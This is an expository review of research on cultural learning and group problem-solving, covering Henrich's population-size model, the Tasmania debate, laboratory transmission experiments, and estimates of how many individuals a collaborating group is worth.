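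If intelligence or accurate copying is so useful, many species should have evolved it, and neither account easily explains why only our ancestors did. Boyd and Richerson answer that the mental equipment for accurate copying takes substantial resources and isn't worth having until there is something complicated to copy, so it must have begun as a side effect of another ability, perhaps predicting what rivals will do. Pinker answers that our ancestors happened to have a set of traits that made intelligence unusually useful. Stout and Hecht object that we would then have to explain why only our ancestors had the right starting point.

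Their own proposal makes it harder to separate learning alone from learning from others. To copy a skilled movement, a person has to match it to movements they can already make, and brain scans suggest that people use much of the same circuitry to watch an action as to perform it. The connections in this circuitry are more developed in humans than in chimpanzees, and more developed in chimpanzees than in macaques. They also change with experience, even in adults learning to make stone tools. If both kinds of learning depend on shared circuits, evolution could have improved both at once, and experience would continue to shape both.

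Scott-Phillips (2022), in *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?*, doubts that humans have any adaptations specifically for passing on culture. He compares culture to epidemics, which spread through human populations although human bodies did not evolve to spread them. Ideas might likewise spread as a side effect of how people evolved to deal with one another in small groups, above all by communicating.

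Infants will copy a pointless action, such as tapping a box before opening it. This is some evidence for special adaptations, because it suggests that infants evolved to absorb customs they don't understand. Scott-Phillips replies that infants do this reliably only when the adult is plainly trying to communicate, and that they assume, as anyone would, that the adult is showing them something relevant. Henrich cites research in which children worked out how a tool functions when they were learning from a person, but not when they had the same evidence without a person. He takes this as a sign that mechanical reasoning evolved to serve cultural learning. The result fits Scott-Phillips's view about as well, since a person who shows a child something is communicating.

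Estimating the gain from teaching does not require settling this dispute, because a child who learns to make a hook by watching gains just as much whether the ability to learn evolved for transmitting culture or for dealing with neighbours. However, the individual-cognition view gives a reason to expect higher solo baselines on problems that people can reason out with time and materials. The nine children who solved the puzzle box alone are weak evidence for this view.

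### Schooling and the rise in IQ scores

In their 2018 meta-analysis *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raises IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points. The average IQ is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

The main difficulty is that children who do well on tests also tend to stay in school longer. Some of the studies adjusted for an earlier test score and found a gain of about 1 point per year of schooling. Others used changes in the law that forced whole cohorts to stay longer, and found a gain of about 2 points. A third group compared children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling. These studies found a gain of about 5 points, but the researchers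 usually tested children who were still at school, and some of that gain may fade.

All three designs measure the effect of one more year of schooling on people who already have several, in a society full of books and numbers. Multiplying that effect by twelve would not give the effect of an entire education, because the first year of reading may matter far more than the twelfth, or may matter little without the others. IQ also has no true zero, so someone who scores 120 is not 20 percent cleverer than someone who scores 100, and a gain in IQ points can't show that schooling multiplies ability by some factor.

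The long rise in IQ scores, which researchers call the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn, reflects changes that affected everyone. Through much of the twentieth century, average scores in industrial countries rose by about three points a decade. At that pace, someone with an average score today would have outscored about 98 percent of people a century ago. Genes can't have changed that fast, so the cause must be mostly environmental.

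Teaching can't be credited with all 30 points, because nutrition and health improved over the same period and people became used to taking tests. The gains were largest on abstract puzzles and smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic. By today's standards the average person of a century ago would score about 70, near the usual threshold for intellectual disability, yet people then ran farms and businesses. The rise probably reflects new habits of abstract thought more than a general growth in problem-solving ability.

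### Which tasks the evidence covers

The experiments with a measured baseline give these ratios.

| Task | Without the help | With it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone flakes made, adults | 16 | 25 | 1.6 |
| Final stage of the puzzle box, ages 3–4 | 26% | 43% | 1.7 |
| Chance that a blow yields a usable flake, adults | 3% | 10% | 3 or more |
| Making a hook, ages 5–6 | 16% | 76% | about 5 |
| Making a hook, ages 4–5 | 0–7% | 68% | about 10 or more |

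These problems take minutes, and a person working alone sometimes solves them. In every case, the learner has also had most of an ordinary upbringing and lacks only one piece of knowledge or one kind of help. For such tasks, a forecaster can reasonably assume that teaching and imitation multiply the success rate by about 1.5 to 10, with the higher figures where people working alone rarely succeed.

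The range does not apply to smelting nickel or finding areas with calculus. Hardly anyone would work these out alone from nothing, so no affordable experiment could measure the solo rate. Multiplying the small ratios for each step would assume that the steps are independent and that someone starting from nothing would know what they were. Estimates of the social contribution to such tasks have to come from records of how long whole populations took to develop the methods, and of what happened when a population lost touch with others.

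## How knowledge accumulates across generations

Because researchers can't observe a population developing a technology over a thousand years under controlled conditions, they use mathematical models, experiments in which groups of volunteers stand in for generations, and counts of the tools that historical societies used. Much of this work supports the idea that a population's skills depend on how many people can learn from one another. But critics dispute both the models and the field data, and estimates of the size of this effect differ enormously.

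### Deriving Henrich's equation

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) derived an equation for the change in a population's average skill from one generation to the next. It applies, for example, to apprentice bow-makers who all copy the best master.

Henrich assumes that the skill scores of N bow-makers follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high scores. If the curve peaks at a and has spread β, the average score is a + 0.577β. The best of the N bow-makers will score a + β(0.577 + ln N) on average, where ln is the natural logarithm.

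1. The best bow-maker's lead over the average is the difference between those two scores, which is β ln N.
2. Everyone in the next generation copies the best bow-maker. The most common result is α below the master's score, and the results vary with the same spread β, so the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the master.
3. The average therefore changes by the master's lead minus the learners' shortfall, which is β ln N − (α − 0.577β), or −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

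Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can keep a skill, N = e^(α/β − 0.577).

| α divided by β | Smallest population that keeps the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

A skill with a ratio of 7 survives among 616 bow-makers and slowly decays among 600. With a ratio of 8, a population of 4,000 gains 0.87β per generation, but if it shrinks to 1,000 it loses 0.52β. In Henrich's account, the loss continues until people fall back on simpler tools with a lower ratio. They may reinvent the better tool many times, but too few people copy it for it to last.

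The pace of improvement rises with the logarithm of the number of learners, so going from 1,000 learners to a million adds only as much to that pace as going from one learner to 1,000.

### Objections to the assumptions

The logarithm comes from the long tail of the Gumbel curve. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, considers a suggestion that Henrich's result may be an artefact of choosing that curve. Henrich found the same pattern with a logistic curve, but that has the same kind of tail. On an ordinary bell curve, the best of 1,000 people is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of a million about 4.9. A thousandfold increase in population therefore raises the master's lead by about half on a bell curve, but doubles it on the Gumbel curve.

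A second objection concerns whom people copy. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point to ethnographic studies in which children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In their simulations, population size made no difference when everyone copied a parent, or when everyone copied the majority. They also note that skill depends on practice, so a shrinking population could compensate by practising more.

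Henrich had already considered people who copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise. The change in skill is then p times as large, and the threshold stays the same. This holds only if children match their parents' skill on average. If they fall as far short of a parent as they would of the best person, the threshold rises steeply, from 616 to about 380,000 when p is one half and the spread of skill is the same.

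In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that the ethnographic studies show learning in two stages. People first learn from their parents, then switch if they see someone better, as Aka foragers in central Africa do when they learn from great hunters. This makes the model more plausible for skills that vary visibly from person to person, but it doesn't support any particular threshold.

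### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds of others, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

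The archaeological record suggests that some of this difference arose because Tasmanians lost technology they once had. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old, and none in layers younger than about 3,500 years. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met refused fish with disgust. Stone tools, however, became somewhat finer. Henrich's model can produce this mixture of loss and improvement, because N can fall below the threshold for maintaining hard skills while remaining high enough for easier ones to keep improving.

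Henrich estimates that any one craft had 800 to 1,000 potential learners in Tasmania at contact. He starts from a population estimate of 4,000, leaves out children, and assumes that men and women had different crafts. If the pool of learners before isolation had been 4,000, the lost skills must have had a ratio of α to β between about 7.5 and 8.9. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would measure α and β by experiment. Without such measurements, nobody can check whether the ratio for making bone points falls in that range.

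Other archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth the effort in a cold, maritime climate. Henrich counters that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived on similar food in a colder place and used bows, barbed spears, seal nets and sewn clothing. There were at least twice as many of them, and they were in contact with larger groups to the north.

The more damaging objection is that Tasmanians may never have had most of the missing tools. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Afterwards, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, but Henrich describes crude rafts that women swam beside and pulled along. The fish bones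 are also disputed. They might have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, but that would not explain why seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop.

Henrich replies that if Tasmanians never fished, their failure to start is just as puzzling. But only losing a skill, not failing to invent it, would show a population falling below a threshold. When Henrich and colleagues answered Vaesen in 2016, they left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little depended on it. The one undisputed loss involves a simple tool, which is poor support for a model in which the hardest skills are lost first.

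### Groups in the laboratory

Experimenters can control the number of learners. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw demonstrations of how to draw simple arrowheads and complex fishing nets. They then had 15 rounds to make their own, during which they could look at another group member's work and its score.

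The larger groups were more likely to improve their tools and to keep making both kinds. *Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) responded with an estimate that a single player would have a 20 percent chance of still making nets at the end. The last column of the table below shows how often a group would contain at least one net-maker if each member independently had that chance.

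| Group size | Number of groups | Groups still making nets | Expected from independent players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 47% | 36% |
| 4 | 12 | 58% | 59% |
| 8 | 12 | 83% | 83% |
| 16 | 12 | 92% | 97% |

The two columns of percentages are close. On this measure, a group of sixteen people in contact with one another preserved the net about as well as sixteen people working separately would have, so the group was equivalent to about sixteen individuals. Derex points out that this is the mechanism in the models, where more people means more chances that somebody does well. An individual's chance of making nets rose with group size, but not by a statistically significant amount. The estimate for a single player is an extrapolation, because nobody in the experiment played alone.

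Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014) compared learners who could see the work of one predecessor with learners who could see the work of five. Over ten laboratory generations, those who saw five got steadily better at an image-editing task, while those who saw one did not improve. In a second experiment, which began with trained experts, knot-tying skills declined faster among learners with one predecessor. In a study of 80 participants solving jigsaw puzzles, Kempe and Mesoudi found a similar advantage for larger groups (*An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*).

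Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) found the opposite with paper planes in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*. They had 543 students build planes in chains of eight generations, after looking at one, two or four planes from the previous generation. When students saw one plane, flights lengthened by 1.21 metres between the first generation and the eighth. Flight distance did not change reliably when they saw two or four, even though the best plane they saw was better than in the one-plane chains. Students who worked alone and each built eight planes improved by 1.38 metres.

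Fay and colleagues made everyone look at every plane, whereas Derex's and Muthukrishna's participants could go straight to the best example. People who saw more planes copied less closely, perhaps because they could not keep four designs in mind. A larger population therefore seems to help when learners can tell who is best and ignore the rest. The students who worked alone also had eight times as much building practice, so their result doesn't show that social learning was useless.

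Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, count five experiments that found a benefit from group size and two that did not. In most of the five, people could combine ideas from several others, which does not happen in Henrich's model. The experiments therefore support Henrich's equation less well than they support the general claim that larger groups have an advantage.

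### Partly connected groups

Combining ideas requires people to have different ideas. Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology* describes an experiment, published by Derex and the anthropologist Robert Boyd in 2016, in which players developed a virtual remedy to stop the spread of a virus. They could refine a remedy step by step or combine discoveries from different lines of work. When everyone could see everyone else's results, players tended to converge on the same line and had little left to combine. Less connected groups stayed more diverse and innovated faster.

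In an earlier study, *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) used both human and computer-controlled players. Groups produced artefacts more complex than any isolated individual could make in the same time, and large, partly connected populations did best. The players' reasoning ability was also important to their innovations, which supports Pinker's position.

The best amount of contact probably depends on the skill. Learners in these games received accurate information about each solution and could adopt it immediately. Learning a real craft takes repeated demonstrations, so Derex and Mesoudi suggest that dense networks may suit skills that are hard to learn, while sparse networks may suit ideas that are easy to learn and check.

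### Improvement without understanding

Populations can also improve a tool that none of their members understands. In a 2019 experiment by Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, chains of participants took turns adjusting weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person saw some of the previous person's settings and the resulting speeds. The wheels got faster along the chain, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would roll faster. In another version, people also passed on their theories of how the wheel worked, but this did not speed up progress. Most of the theories covered only one of the relevant factors, and learners who received them explored fewer settings.

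This is stronger evidence for the cultural account than the corn and wood ash example, because the experimenters could test what people understood at each step. But anyone could see within seconds whether a new setting was faster. Where feedback is slow or noisy, as in medicine, people without a correct theory may be unable to tell a real improvement from a chance result.

The choice of whom to copy matters too. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) asked 3,450 people to put hidden items in order and pass their methods down through 12 generations. A few people discovered efficient sorting algorithms. These usually survived when learners could choose a successful teacher. When learners could not choose, poorer methods that were easier to pass on often replaced them.

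*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a strategy that people almost never discover. Its 1,155 participants chose paths through a network of rewards in which the best route began with losses. Among the 600 people in 15 all-human populations, one found this strategy and four others learned it. The researchers started another 15 populations, each with five people and three machine players that had found the strategy by practising on 1,000 networks. The machines took part only in the first generation, but people in nine of these 15 populations were still using the strategy in the fifth and last generation.

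In those mixed populations, between 30 and 50 percent of the people in each generation could describe the strategy in writing. Only one in 600 people discovered it alone, so a learner was roughly 200 times as likely to have it as someone working alone. On easier tasks, teaching made people only 1.5 to 10 times as likely to have the solution. The 200-fold estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single discovery. Participants could also see average scores, and 87 percent picked the highest-scoring demonstrator available, much as Henrich's model assumes. The strategy still died out in six of the populations.

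Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) found accumulation outside the laboratory in 14 years of entries to online programming contests, where contestants could see and copy one another's code. Successful tweaks (small changes to the current best entry) outnumbered successful leaps (new approaches) by 16 to 1. Leaps varied much more in quality than tweaks. As each contest went on, the entries became better and more alike, so contestants were gradually reducing the variety that leaps draw on.

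Counting tweaks does not settle how much individual talent matters, since one leap may be worth more than 16 tweaks.

### Population and tools in the field

Islands are a good place to test the theory because the sea limits contact between societies. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing gear of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tools and the working parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef had one part, and a baited crab trap with a lever had 16. Islands with more people had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71.

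Contact with other islands may explain some of the exceptions. Yap, with under 5,000 people and a lot of contact, had 43 kinds of tool, while Manus, with 13,000 people and little contact, had 28. But the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people and a lot of contact, had only 19. Ten societies are too few to separate the effects of population size and contact with any confidence.

Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same pattern among 40 farming and herding groups. Population size accounted for 27 to 39 percent of the variation in their toolkits, depending on the measure. These percentages don't measure how many more tools a larger population would have.

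Hunter-gatherers do not fit Henrich's model, which links population size to the complexity of tools. Vaesen and colleagues excluded every test that looked at population alone, since harsh environments and frequent moves also affect what people carry. Of the eight remaining studies, one on Oceania and one on food producers linked population to complexity. The other six did not, and four of those found that only environmental risk mattered. People who face a bad season with few alternatives seem to make more specialised gear, such as the Inuit harpoon. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) goes further, stating that all the data on hunter-gatherers support the risk explanation and contradict Henrich's model.

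Derex and Mesoudi note that some of the six studies reuse the same data, so the count of six against two overstates the case. They also argue that risk determines how much technology people need, while population limits how much they can sustain. A large population in a gentle climate might own few tools because it has no use for more. But according to Vaesen and colleagues, neither of the two supportive studies accounted for larger farming societies having more specialists, who can each master a harder craft through longer practice.

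### Census size, effective population and contact

The models use the effective population, which is the number of people who share information. This can be much larger than the number of people who live in a place, which is what a census counts. A band of 50 foragers who meet their neighbours at gatherings may be learning from thousands of people. Henrich and colleagues therefore reject the hunter-gatherer results, which use census figures and mostly come from well-connected groups on continents.

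*Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues, 2023) shows that very little contact between groups is enough to break the link between a group's size and the number of tools it has. In the simulation, an isolated group of 200 people settles at 40 tools. When one person moves between that group and a neighbouring group of 400 every few hundred time steps, the smaller group ends up with about 135 tools. An isolated population would need about 367 people to hold that many. The neighbours lack about 55 of the 135 tools, so the smaller group's toolkit isn't just a copy of the larger group's.

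Archaeologists could hardly detect visits that rare. This defence is therefore reasonable, but it also lets supporters of the theory attribute almost any negative result to unrecorded contact. A fair test would need records of who met whom, and most prehistoric societies left none.

### How strongly numbers matter

A forecaster mainly needs to know how much accumulated knowledge grows with the number of learners. Existing answers differ widely. *Greater than the sum of its parts*, for example, presents a model in which a larger population both invents more tools and loses fewer of them. Together, these two effects make the number of tools grow with the square of population size, and the number of tools made by combining other tools grow with the fourth power.

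| Basis for the estimate | Effect of ten times as many people |
|---|---|
| Henrich's model | Adds 2.3β to the change in average skill per generation |
| Malekula compared with Hawaii | About 2 times as many kinds of tool |
| *Greater than the sum of its parts*, most tools | 100 times as many |
| *Greater than the sum of its parts*, combined tools | 10,000 times as many |

In the comparison of the two islands, the number of tools grows roughly as population to the power of 0.3. This estimate is based on fishing gear in two places with different reefs and different amounts of contact, so it can't be applied to algebra or steelmaking.

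Henrich's logarithm doesn't prove that returns diminish quickly, either, because it applies to a skill score with no natural unit. If every additional β of skill doubled what a bow-maker could produce, ten times as many learners would multiply the growth in output by about five in every generation. The logarithm also describes the speed of improvement, and total improvement depends on how long it continues.

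The evidence on connection is more consistent. A forecaster should count only the people who exchange information, and expect less from a crowd in which everyone follows the same leader. Records of modern research are a better source for the exponent than fish-hooks, because they show both how many people were working and what they produced. Without such records for the technology in question, it is safer to run the calculation with exponents from well below 1 to at least 2, and to distrust any conclusion that depends on the choice of exponent.

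## How much a group gains by working on a problem together

People bring inherited knowledge to any problem they solve together. The contribution of that knowledge is harder to measure than the gain from working together, because experimenters can measure the latter by giving the same problem to groups and to people working alone. To express this gain as an equivalent number of individuals, they also need a baseline for how well several people do without talking to each other.

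### The Lorge and Solomon baseline

If each of k people, working alone, has a probability p of solving a puzzle, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.2 and k = 5, this is 67 percent. Five people who never speak to each other are therefore more than three times as likely as one person to produce a solution.

Now suppose a real group of five solves the puzzle half the time. The number of solo workers who would do equally well is the n for which 1 − 0.8^n = 0.5, which is ln(0.5) / ln(0.8), or about 3.1. For a group success rate G and a solo success rate p, the formula is n = ln(1 − G) / ln(1 − p). Five people working separately would succeed about 67% of the time, as long as someone could recognise the right answer afterwards. The group therefore has a process loss, a shortfall from what its members' abilities allow, of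 17 percentage points, or 1.9 people.

Lorge and Solomon (1955) used this baseline in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* to re-examine a well-known experiment by the psychologist Marjorie Shaw. She had given three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. Two involved getting people across a river in a small boat, and the third was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs one at a time. The last column below shows the formula's results for Shaw's data.

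| Puzzle | Solved alone | Solved by groups | Baseline for four people | Equivalent individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands | 3 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 46% | 5.9 |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 0% | No finite figure |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 | 2 of 5 | 33% | 5.1 |

Shaw had credited the groups' success to discussion, in which members caught one another's mistakes. Lorge and Solomon found that the baseline could explain the results on the first and third puzzles, since the remaining differences could easily be due to chance. There were only five groups, so one more success on the first puzzle would have raised the estimate of how many people a group was worth from 5.9 to 10.4, and one fewer would have lowered it to 3.3. The baseline failed on the second puzzle, which no solo student solved. But the true solo success rate could still have been as high as about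 14 percent, and at that rate a group would have been worth about six people.

### How a group can be worth more than its headcount

Lorge and Solomon also showed how a group could beat the baseline even if discussion made nobody cleverer. In the husbands puzzle, someone has to realise that the boat should sometimes carry fewer people than it can hold, and the rest is fairly mechanical. If one member can do only the first part and another only the second, they can solve the puzzle together but not alone.

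If 15 percent of people can do both parts of a problem, 15 percent only the first, 15 percent only the second and 55 percent neither, a group of four will succeed 61 percent of the time if its members pool their abilities. That is almost exactly the rate Shaw observed, but the percentages were chosen to fit the data, so the match shows only that pooling could explain the result.

The gain from working together grows quickly with the number of steps in a problem. Suppose one person in ten can do each step, and being good at one step doesn't affect the chance of being good at another.

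| Steps | One person succeeds | Five people pooling their steps succeed | Equivalent individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 41% | 5 |
| 2 | 1% | 17% | 18 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 7% | 71 |

This is probably the best argument for expecting large gains from collaboration on hard problems. It assumes that members can tell when a step is right and that different people are good at different steps. If the same tenth of the population can do all three steps, the figure in the last row drops back to five.

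*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), by the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues, provides experimental evidence that groups can beat the baseline. It used a code-breaking task in which each of ten letters stood for a different digit. On each trial, solvers proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, and then made a guess about the code and learned whether it was right. A clever sum could reveal a lot. For example, the ten digits add up to 45, so adding all ten letters identifies the letters for 4 and 5.

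In a study of 760 students described in Scientific American's *Better Than Individuals*, groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex sums. Pairs did no better than two separate people. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also found that groups of three beat the best individuals on a similar task.

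The best of five people is usually better than the best of three, and so harder for a group to beat. But Laughlin's groups of four and five did no better than his groups of three. The third person seems to have added a lot and the next two very little, so it would be a mistake to extend the trend to a group of fifty.

### Process loss and difficult tasks

In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner traced process loss to poor coordination and weaker motivation. Members may duplicate work or talk over a good idea, and they may try less hard when others share the job.

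Brainstorming groups have a large process loss. They usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately. To find out why, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe put people in separate rooms with lights that showed when somebody else was talking (*Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, 1987). People who had to wait for their turn produced far fewer ideas than people who could speak at any time, so waiting caused much of the loss.

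The difficulty of a task can affect whether working in a group is worthwhile. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people assigned students to rooms, scoring points for matching students' preferences and obeying rules such as "B and E must be neighbours". An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. Everyone first did several of these tasks alone. The researchers then put 591 people into groups of three, who could chat by text, and had 237 others continue alone.

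At every level of difficulty, the groups scored higher than a randomly chosen individual but slightly lower than whichever of three individuals had the best earlier score. On easy versions, the groups were also less efficient, measured as score divided by time taken. On the hardest version, they were as fast as the fastest individuals and more efficient than the most efficient ones.

Because the software recorded every move, Almaatouq and colleagues could measure how groups spent their time. Groups wasted time exploring after they had found their best solution, and more time agreeing to stop. These losses were about the same at every level of difficulty. The main benefit, reaching a best solution sooner, appeared only on harder versions of the task. About 14 percent of the time, groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6 percent for the highest-scoring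 individuals.

A fixed loss of time matters less on longer jobs. Suppose three people can split a job equally but need 10 minutes of discussion. Together they would take 12 minutes to do a job that takes one person 6 minutes, but only 30 minutes to do a job that takes one person 60 minutes.

The three people still use 90 person-minutes on the longer job, 50 percent more than one person working alone. The efficiency scores in the room experiment have the same limitation, because they are based on elapsed time and don't account for the number of people working. A manager who knew which person was fastest could have got a result just as quickly with a third of the labour. A forecaster converting person-hours into computation should therefore treat those results as evidence about speed.

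### Are some groups generally more intelligent?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a statistic called the general intelligence factor, or g. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores, about as much as g does in individual tests.

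Each group then played checkers against a computer. A group's c correlated with its performance at 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its members' average intelligence correlated with performance at only 0.18, which could have been due to chance. A second study, of 152 groups, gave similar results. In groups with a higher c, members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and shared speaking turns more equally.

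Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor, c. How a group collaborated predicted c best, followed by the members' individual skill. However, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that all 22 studies came from the same research team and used that team's own tests.

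Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six earlier samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some groups had hardly tried, which would lower their scores on every task and could look like low general ability. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that their critics had misread some of the evidence, and that the data did not support attributing the correlations to members' effort or abilities. They agreed that the tests needed improvement.

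Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta made a different objection in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). They also found a general factor in group performance, c, but in their analysis the members' average IQ accounted for around 80 percent of the differences between groups. On this view, c mostly reflects the members' individual general intelligence, g.

In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) report that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the original result succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. On average, c correlated at 0.26 with performance on a separate task, half the figure from the checkers game. The correlation for average IQ was 0.06, but that estimate came from five samples, and older reviews had put it at 0.28. About 80 percent of the studies were too small to detect such relationships reliably.

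Averaging also makes IQ look less important than it is. Individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15 points, but the average IQs of randomly chosen trios have a standard deviation of only about 8.7. The groups in these experiments therefore differed less in IQ than their members did, so IQ could explain less of the variation in group performance.

Support for a single factor has also weakened among its proponents. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the same 1,356 groups and favoured a hierarchy with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning. Some groups are probably better than others across a range of tasks, but there is only weak evidence that this advantage is largely independent of members' intelligence.

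A forecaster can't use c to estimate how much people gain by working together. Like heritability, c describes differences, in this case between groups. If every group did half as well as its members would have done separately, the same groups could still do best on every task, and c would be just as strong.

### Navigating a ship

Equivalent individuals are harder to calculate when members each do a different part of a job. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a job of this kind aboard US Navy ships and described it in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). When a large ship is near land, a team works out its position every few minutes:

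1. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight landmarks through a telescopic instrument that shows the direction of each one.
2. They report these bearings by telephone to a recorder, who writes them in a log.
3. A plotter sets each bearing on a protractor and draws a line on the chart through the landmark. The ship is where the lines cross.
4. The plotter then predicts the ship's next position, which helps the team choose landmarks for the next round.

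Two lines are enough to give a position. The team draws a third as a check, because a bad bearing makes the three lines form a large triangle instead of meeting near a point.

The sailors taking bearings don't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't need to see the shore. Nobody does trigonometry, because drawing lines on an accurate chart gives the same answer. The surveyors who measured the coast did part of the work years earlier. Hutchins concluded that the ship's navigation is a computation carried out by the whole system of people and instruments, and that this system's abilities differ from those of any person in it.

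In open water, where a ship needs its position less often, one sailor takes the bearings and plots them alone, but near land one person can't keep up. The number of equivalent individuals therefore depends on the deadline. With half an hour per position, the team may be equivalent to little more than one competent sailor. If the limit is three minutes, a sailor working alone may never finish in time, and then no number of sailors working separately would match the team.

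Hutchins also saw the team lose its main compass while entering harbour. For each bearing, the team now had to add the reading from a magnetic compass, two corrections for magnetic error and the landmark's direction relative to the bow. They divided this arithmetic in different ways and, over dozens of bearings, settled into an efficient arrangement that nobody had planned. This is only one incident, but it suggests that a team can find a good division of labour without any member understanding the whole of it, much as Derex's participants improved a wheel they did not understand.

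### Knowing who knows what

The navigation team had official roles, but other groups have to learn whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term transactive memory for a system in which people remember different things and know who remembers what. Five people who each remember a different 100 facts have 500 as a group, compared with 100 if they all remember the same ones. But each member can use the other 400 only by knowing whom to ask.

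Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote tested whether groups perform better when their members have trained together in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (1995). They taught people to assemble a radio, either alone or in groups of three. A week later, everyone assembled a radio in a group of three. Groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained alone.

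Training together seems to help mostly because people learn who is good at what, rather than because they become more comfortable with one another. In *Exploring the Performance Benefits of Group Training* (2000), Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky trained some people separately and then gave them written information about their partners' skills. Groups of these people did about as well as groups that had trained together.

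Most laboratory groups consist of strangers who work together for less than an hour. They have little chance to build a transactive memory, so experiments with them probably understate what an experienced team gains. An experienced team also loses more when a member leaves, because that person takes away knowledge nobody else has.

### Estimates for different kinds of task

When a problem has one correct answer, how much a group gains depends heavily on whether its members can recognise that answer when they see it. Suppose five people each have a 20 percent chance of finding it. If the answer is obvious once someone points it out, one correct member is enough. If it is hard to verify, the others may be persuaded only when two people agree, or may insist on a majority.

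| Correct members needed | Group succeeds | Equivalent individuals |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 5 |
| Two | 26% | 1.4 |
| Three, a majority | 6% | 0.3 |

With majority voting, this group does worse than one person working alone. Voting helps when most people are likely to be right. If each person had a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority would be correct 68 percent of the time, but the group would still be worth only about 1.3 individuals.

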